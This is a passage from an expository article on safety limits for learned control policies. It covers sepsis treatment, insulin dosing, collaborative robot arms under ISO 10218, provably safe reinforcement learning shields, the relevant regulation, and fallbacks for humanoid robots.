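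Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The policy would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found that the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%) when doctors' decisions matched the policy's.

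This is much better evidence than the AI Clinician had, but it is fragile. The link with mortality lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally, though neither change affects what vasopressin does in the body. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of agreement and the risk of death by about 46% could explain the whole result. The records did not show when doctors controlled the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess, and that timing could easily affect both survival and later treatment.

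Clinicians responded cautiously. The Bottom Line's review of the study, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had not shown a significant reduction in deaths. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, a director of critical care, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits for starting the drug.

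Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. Such a trial is feasible. It would need roughly 2,900 patients, fewer than a third of the number in the outside hospitals' records, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%.

### Insulin and a fallback that works

Insulin dosing for diabetes is closer to the braking car. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, so the effects of a dose can be seen within hours. Gottesman and colleagues mention that a glucose policy can earn a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range, whereas the outcome for their sepsis policy is known only at the end. An insulin pump also has a simple fallback for low glucose, which is to stop delivering insulin.

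That fallback has a delay, much like a stopping distance, because insulin already injected keeps working for several hours. Suppose each unit of active insulin will lower a person's glucose by 2 mmol/L, and the level must not fall below 4. Ignoring food and the glucose that the liver releases, a dose is safe if

G − 2I ≥ 4,

where G is the present glucose level and I the active insulin after the dose. At 8 mmol/L with one unit already active, the person can take at most one more. If exercise then makes each unit lower glucose by 3 mmol/L, the level falls to 2, which is dangerously low, and switching off the pump no longer helps. The patient has to eat sugar. Stopping insulin for too long is dangerous too, because the body then starts to produce harmful acids.

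Manufacturers have put such limits into insulin pumps without using reinforcement learning. In the PROLOG trial, which Gregory Forlenza and colleagues published in 2018, a pump stopped delivering insulin when it predicted low glucose within the next half hour. The 103 participants used it for three weeks and an ordinary sensor-equipped pump for another three. Their glucose was typically below 3.9 mmol/L for 2.6% of the time with the feature and 3.2% without it, so the feature reduced low glucose by about nine minutes a day but did not eliminate it. The only severe episode of low glucose occurred without the feature.

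Learned dosing has less evidence behind it. In a 2023 trial reported by Guangyu Wang and colleagues, a policy trained with a learned model of patients recommended insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low glucose. With only 16 patients, the true rate of such episodes could still be as high as 17%. Physicians supervised the treatment and there was no comparison group, so the trial cannot show how much of the safety came from the policy. PROLOG's safety result can be attributed to the rule that stopped the pump, because that rule was the only difference between the two periods.

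### Dose limits for sepsis

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to set safety limits for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included Komorowski and the safety engineer Ibrahim Habli, followed parts of the AMLAS process for building a safety case. Clinical experts defined four dangerous decisions, two of which are failures to treat. The team then counted how often doctors had made each one in 984,269 recorded decisions.

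| Dangerous decision | Recorded situations where it was possible | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor at high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid at low blood pressure with signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid at normal blood pressure after a large build-up of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

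Doctors made 21,489 decisions that Festor and colleagues considered dangerous, and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929. That is 12% fewer than the doctors made, but the new policy still recommends something its designers consider dangerous in about one decision out of 52.

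A filter could have reduced that number to zero. All four rules depend only on recorded values and the proposed dose. They never conflict, because two apply at low blood pressure and the other two at normal or high pressure. The filter could therefore find a permitted dose at every step without predicting how the patient would respond.

The case for allowing some violations is that the rules have exceptions. Doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding around the brain, or leave low pressure untreated in someone who is dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude end-of-life patients but expect that some remained, so some of the doctors' "dangerous" decisions were probably correct. A filter that doctors could override would handle these cases better than a penalty, which permits dangerous doses whether or not the patient is an exception.

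The clinicians' deeper objection is that a dose limit does not guarantee any benefit. Festor and colleagues' first rule counts up to 20 ml of fluid an hour as little or none, so a policy that gave every patient 21 ml an hour and no vasopressor would pass all four of their rules but treat almost nobody properly. A limit on each step also does little to limit the total. The fourth rule applies only to doses above 240 ml an hour, so a policy that stays at exactly 240 ml gives almost 5.8 litres in a day without breaking the rule, however much fluid has already built up.

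Supporters of limits can reply that some doses are obviously dangerous and a system should never recommend them. Festor and colleagues rightly call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". A hard dose limit holds even if the off-policy estimate is worthless, and it does little harm if doctors can override it. But it protects patients only from the dangers that somebody listed. Trials are needed to show that the policy helps patients and to justify any limit whose thresholds are in doubt.

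Doctors are the other safeguard, since current sepsis systems only advise. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and invented AI advice. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those where they asked for senior help. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. If 2% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians with the 83% and 29% stopping rates would let 34 unsafe ones through and block about 2,800 safe ones. The unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme, so subtler errors might get through more often.

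Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system's recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 patients, but were significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American physicians six complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. A hard limit cannot improve on poor advice in this way, though physicians cannot guarantee that they will catch every overdose.

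### Software that changes after approval

A policy that keeps learning from new patients raises another problem, because regulators approve a particular version of a device. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also let manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

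The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on these plans for devices that use artificial intelligence in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan must also state whether updates happen automatically and whether every device gets the same one. The device has to keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan generally requires a new submission.

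Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. Both approaches require the manufacturer to say in advance what may change and how it will check the result, so the system cannot change freely in response to its data.

For an insulin system, a plan might allow the software to adjust its estimate of how strongly insulin affects each user, within a fixed range, and require it to restore the old setting if the user's glucose spends more time below 3.9 mmol/L. The rule that stops the pump could stay the same, so an error in learning would not remove the protection against low glucose.

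A sepsis policy is much harder to update under such a plan. The manufacturer could verify after every retraining that the policy still obeys its dose limits, but would have no quick way to tell whether more patients will survive. An off-policy estimate might depend on a few dozen unusual patients, and a new trial for each version would need thousands of patients. Until someone finds a better test, the practical choice is to freeze the policy after a successful trial and allow only changes too small to invalidate the result.

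## Whether robots near people can be kept within limits at each step

A robot arm fixed to a factory floor is easier to make safe than a policy for treating sepsis, because the arm can stop and rarely hurts anyone when it is still. Its makers also know how fast its joints move and how hard they brake. Safety standards for industrial robots therefore already set limits that apply at every moment, whatever program controls the robot.

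The main safety standard is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) revised its second part, which covers complete robot installations, and added most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The new text avoids the term "collaborative robot" because suitability for collaboration depends on the whole application, including whether the arm is fitted with a soft gripper or a knife.

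The standard offers two ways for a robot to work near people, apart from letting a person guide the arm by hand. *Speed-and-separation monitoring* stops a moving robot before anyone can touch it. *Power-and-force limiting* allows contact but limits how hard it can be.

### Stopping before contact

Under speed-and-separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person. The minimum distance has to cover everything that can happen between the moment a sensor measures the person's position and the moment the robot stands still:

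S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the system's reaction time, T_s the time the robot takes to brake, and B its braking distance. C allows for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches past the point where the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the arm then stops in 0.3 s over 0.15 m, and C is 0.2 m. The minimum distance is

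0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m,

or about 1.1 m. More than half of it is the person's own movement, so faster brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach.

The robot can come closer if it slows down. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation solved for the highest permitted speed. The results for this arm, which brakes at 3.3 m/s², are below.

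| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2.12 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

This resembles the minimum following distance for cars, but it assumes only that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, and not that people obey any rules. Someone who runs at 3 m/s from 1.09 m away reaches the arm while it is still moving at about 0.4 m/s. Walking into an arm that has already stopped does not violate the limit, so this is the passive safety that roboticists accept for slow vehicles.

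The rule can make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that moved parts back and forth for 15,000 seconds near a recorded person. With standard monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With a control barrier function that let it dodge the person, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path, which could make it hit a wall or confuse the person. A second version kept the arm within a narrow tube around the path, which reduced its average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm. If that controller finds no safe movement, it brakes as hard as it can.

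Part of the gain comes from a less cautious assumption about how the person moves. The standard calculation assumes the person is always approaching, whereas these controllers measure the person's speed and acceleration and assume the acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. With the team's parameters, an arm takes 0.55 s to stop from 1 m/s. In that time, a person who starts from rest and accelerates towards the arm at 3 m/s² covers 0.45 m, but the margin for unexpected movement is only 0.25 m. Parma and colleagues argue that this margin, together with a new prediction 500 times a second, absorbs the error. But more frequent predictions do not make the arm brake faster, so the controller offers less protection against sudden movements than the rule it replaces.

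### Limiting the force of contact

Stopping early does not work when a person and a robot have to handle the same part. Power-and-force limiting lets them touch, but limits the robot's speed so that a collision stays below the pain threshold. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how the specification turns that threshold into a speed limit.

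The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the soft tissue. As they collide, some of the robot's kinetic energy compresses the spring, until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the compression and the force are greatest. If the tissue can bear a force F without pain, the speed v at impact must satisfy

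½ · m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v² ≤ F²/2k.

The left side is the energy that goes into the tissue, and the right side is the most energy the tissue can store before the force reaches F.

The specification takes the robot's effective mass to be its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 12 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 8 kg. A person's forearm counts as 2 kg. If the forearm tolerates 300 N in a brief contact and has a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, the robot may move at up to 1.19 m/s.

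The permitted speed is much lower if the robot could trap the forearm against a table. The specification's force limits for a lasting contact are at most half those for a contact shorter than half a second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification makes no other change for trapping, although a trapped arm also cannot recoil. They recommend treating a trapped body part as having infinite mass.

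| Situation | Permitted force | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm free to move, brief contact | 300 N | 1.19 m/s |
| Forearm trapped, specification's model | 150 N | 0.59 m/s |
| Forearm trapped and unable to recoil | 150 N | 0.27 m/s |

The inputs are also uncertain. The pain thresholds come largely from a study that applied slow, steady pressure to 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults. The specification's force values typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm². Doubling the area doubles the permitted speed, and a sharp tool reduces it. The simple estimate of the robot's mass is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but in some arm positions it is too low, which permits a painful impact.

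These weaknesses matter less than an error in a car's braking distance would, because the contact limits are set at the onset of pain, which leaves some margin before injury. ISO's annex on separation distances is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it, but the annex with the contact limits is only informative. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact annex adopts the values of the 2016 specification unchanged.

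### A verified layer around a learned policy

Neither method depends on how the robot chooses its movements, so both can protect people from a policy that is still learning. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built speed-and-separation monitoring into the training of a simulated six-joint arm. The arm stood on a table where a person was working and had to reach a given position.

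The policy chooses a target for the joints five times a second, and a planner works out a path to it. Every 4 milliseconds, a safety layer takes the next 4 milliseconds of the planned movement and adds a *failsafe* movement, which follows the same path but brakes to a full stop. It then encloses the arm and the person in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) that contain every position either could reach before the arm has stopped. If none of the arm's capsules overlap the person's, the arm carries out the next 4 milliseconds of the plan. Otherwise, it switches to the last failsafe movement that passed the check. The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so it stays safe by the same induction argument as other safety filters.

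Checking every 4 milliseconds lets the arm work closer to people, because the safety layer has to allow for how far a person could move between checks. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s travels 8 mm in that time. If the layer checked only when the policy made a decision, every 0.2 s, it would have to allow for 40 cm.

When the target positions were random, the policy trained without the layer hit the person in about 20% of episodes, while the moving arm never hit the person with the layer in place. Both policies reached the target in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, though the one without the layer learned slightly faster. Most of the failures with the layer were unavoidable because the person was often blocking the target. In about 10% of episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm.

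The layer helped more when the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The protected policy learned to go around the person, but the unprotected one never learned to get past. It collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes at the end. A collision ended the episode, so the unprotected policy rarely experienced what lay beyond the person.

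These tests simulated the person with a recording of somebody walking up to a table and using a wrench, shifted by up to 20 cm in position and one second in time from episode to episode. The proof covers any movement within the assumed speed limit, but the recording cannot show whether real people stay within that limit. Thumm and Althoff assumed a limit of 2 m/s, while later work from the same group assumed 1.6 m/s, and both papers cite the same ISO standard for their figure. The limit is a convention about how people normally move in a workplace.

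Frequent emergency stops waste time and strain the robot's joints. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) looked for ways to avoid them. They found it hard to choose a penalty for each stop. On one Safety Gym task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while 0.1 taught the robot to avoid stops above all else and ruined its performance. Krasowski and colleagues had found penalties helpful on simpler tasks. The new method checks each of the policy's actions in full before the robot begins it. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the method replaces it with a random action that passes the check or with a shorter movement in the same direction.

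They compared this with a learner whose expected number of emergency stops was limited. A CMDP suits that limit because an unnecessary stop wastes time but injures nobody, and the layer still prevents collisions whatever the learner does. They report no safety violations and few emergency stops with their method, and demonstrated it on a real six-joint arm near people.

Preventing all contact still rules out close teamwork. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the layer to power-and-force limiting. Its system, SARA shield, first checks whether the arm could trap a part of the body. This can happen only where the gap between the arm and a fixed object, or between two parts of the arm, is narrower than that body part and is closing. If trapping is possible, the arm must slow down until its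 kinetic energy is below the limit for a trapped body part. Otherwise a much higher limit applies, because experiments cited in the paper found that serious skin injuries from free contact occur at 5 to 20 times the speed that causes them when the body part is trapped. In the paper's own experiments, the arm's energy at contact stayed below the injury thresholds, and the arm worked considerably faster than with earlier methods.

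The paper also criticises the standard's simplest option, under which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. A heavy robot or a sharp tool can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

SARA shield's guarantee has a gap similar to the one in legal safety on the road. The guarantee assumes that people do not injure themselves by moving into the robot, so it treats the robot's speed as the maximum collision speed. If an arm moves at 0.5 m/s and somebody swings a hand towards it at 1.6 m/s, they collide at 2.1 m/s, with almost 18 times the energy that the check allowed for. Slowing the arm cannot rule out injury, because hitting even a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s can hurt the person's hand.

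### Why the guarantee sits in a separate safety function

Thumm and Althoff timed their check on a laptop, where it took half a millisecond on average. Like a car's safety filter, the layer protects people only while its computer works, so nothing stops the arm if the laptop freezes.

Robot standards address this by assigning protection to *safety functions*, such as stopping when somebody comes too close. The parts that carry out a safety function, including sensors, processor and brakes, need proven reliability. The program that runs the task doesn't need it as long as it cannot override the safety function, so engineers can retrain a learned policy without changing the parts that stop the arm.

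ISO 10218-2 now lists the safety functions a robot application might need and sets a default reliability level for each. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an emergency stop needs performance level c, while a protective stop and a speed limit need level d. Designers may choose other levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. A new class of very weak robots usually needs only level b.

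The levels come from another standard, ISO 13849-1. Level d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Testing alone could hardly confirm such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the components' known failure rates and the way they check each other.

The previous edition also required that no single fault could disable the safety function, which usually meant using two independent channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* reports that this is no longer required if the calculated failure rate is low enough.

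This scheme is poorly suited to a safety filter that is itself a neural network. A second wire protects against the first one breaking because wires break at random times. But a network that mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one will repeat the mistake whenever the same situation arises, and so will a second copy of it. Component data don't measure how often such situations occur.

A filter that runs 250 times a second makes 900,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong approval were dangerous and the errors were independent, level d would allow about one error in a trillion decisions. This target is not exact, because many wrong approvals do no harm and errors come in clusters. But the learned value-based filters in Oh and colleagues' experiments fell far short of it, letting violations through within a few hundred thousand steps.

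A network can still help if a conventional check can override it, as with the learned backup policy in PS2-RL. In a factory, the safety function would then consist of the check, the model it uses and an ordinary stop. Perception is harder to separate from the safety function. Parma and colleagues write that certified systems for tracking people in real time have begun to reach the market since a technical specification for them appeared in 2022. Without a certified system, a layer like Thumm and Althoff's depends on cameras whose failure rate nobody has established.

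### European law on safety components that learn

In the European Union, the use of learning in a safety function has become a legal question. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software-testing company Solid Sands, notes that the regulation extends mandatory safety requirements to software and AI functions that the directive covered only indirectly.

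Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the list also includes machines with such a safety system built in.

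It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as "self-evolving". Taken literally, the term excludes such a network, because its behaviour no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term does cover it, because the unpredictability the law is meant to control comes from training, whether or not the system continues to learn. It concludes that most machine-learning components in safety functions will probably fall under the stricter rules. Certifiers earn money from such assessments, but the argument is reasonable, because a frozen network is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

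On either reading, the wording favours putting a conventional safety function around a learned policy. The policy then only proposes movements, so it is not a safety component and can keep learning as long as nobody's safety depends on what it learns. A neural-network filter would need an independent assessment if Intertek is right, and a filter that adapts in use would need one either way.

Following ISO 10218 gives manufacturers some legal certainty. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed the 2025 edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a robot that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The listing is under the old directive, which the regulation replaces less than five months later.

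### Robots that fall when they stop

Everything so far relies on stopping as a safe fallback. A humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, and it falls if its power fails. An emergency stop, which ends all dangerous movement in a robot arm, may therefore cause a dangerous fall in a humanoid.

If the centre of mass of a 60 kg humanoid drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules. Only part of that energy would reach a person, but the total is about 400 times the 1.1 joules or so that the forearm in the example above could absorb without pain.

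Keeping people out of reach of a robot that can fall over takes far more space than keeping them out of reach of a robot arm. A rigid body 1.7 m tall that starts to topple from a slight lean takes about 1.2 s to reach the floor, and a person can walk 1.9 m in that time. Adding these two distances, everyone would have to stay about 3.6 m away from the robot at all times, compared with 1.1 m from the arm.

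The alternative is an active fallback, such as stepping to a standstill, kneeling or sitting down. Even the simplest of these depends on the surroundings. In a common simplified model, which treats the body as a point mass at a constant height h, a robot moving at speed v can come to rest in one step only by placing its foot

v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, that is 0.3 m. If a person's foot or the edge of a stair is there, the robot needs several steps and enough free floor for them. The control-invariant set therefore has to include the state of the floor and the people on it, as well as the robot's own balance.

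An active fallback also requires more components to be reliable. An arm's brakes can engage by themselves when the power fails, but a humanoid that kneels needs its battery, motors, balance sensors and control software to work for another second or two. All of them therefore become part of the safety function. If the balance controller is a learned policy, the objections to a neural-network filter also apply to it, and the new European rules may too. Simulating the fallback before every action, as PS2-RL does, would be a natural remedy, but a walking humanoid is much harder to model than Yun and colleagues' drone.

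Existing standards offer little help. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) finds that most assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable without power. According to BSI, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. BSI adds that such machines are already in use.

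A dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, is at the committee-draft stage. According to ISO, it covers legged and wheeled industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public and excludes home robots. A second part will cover installing such robots for particular tasks. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Until then, a manufacturer who wants humanoids to work beside people has to justify the fallback in its own safety case, and the easiest fallback to defend is still a fence around the robot.
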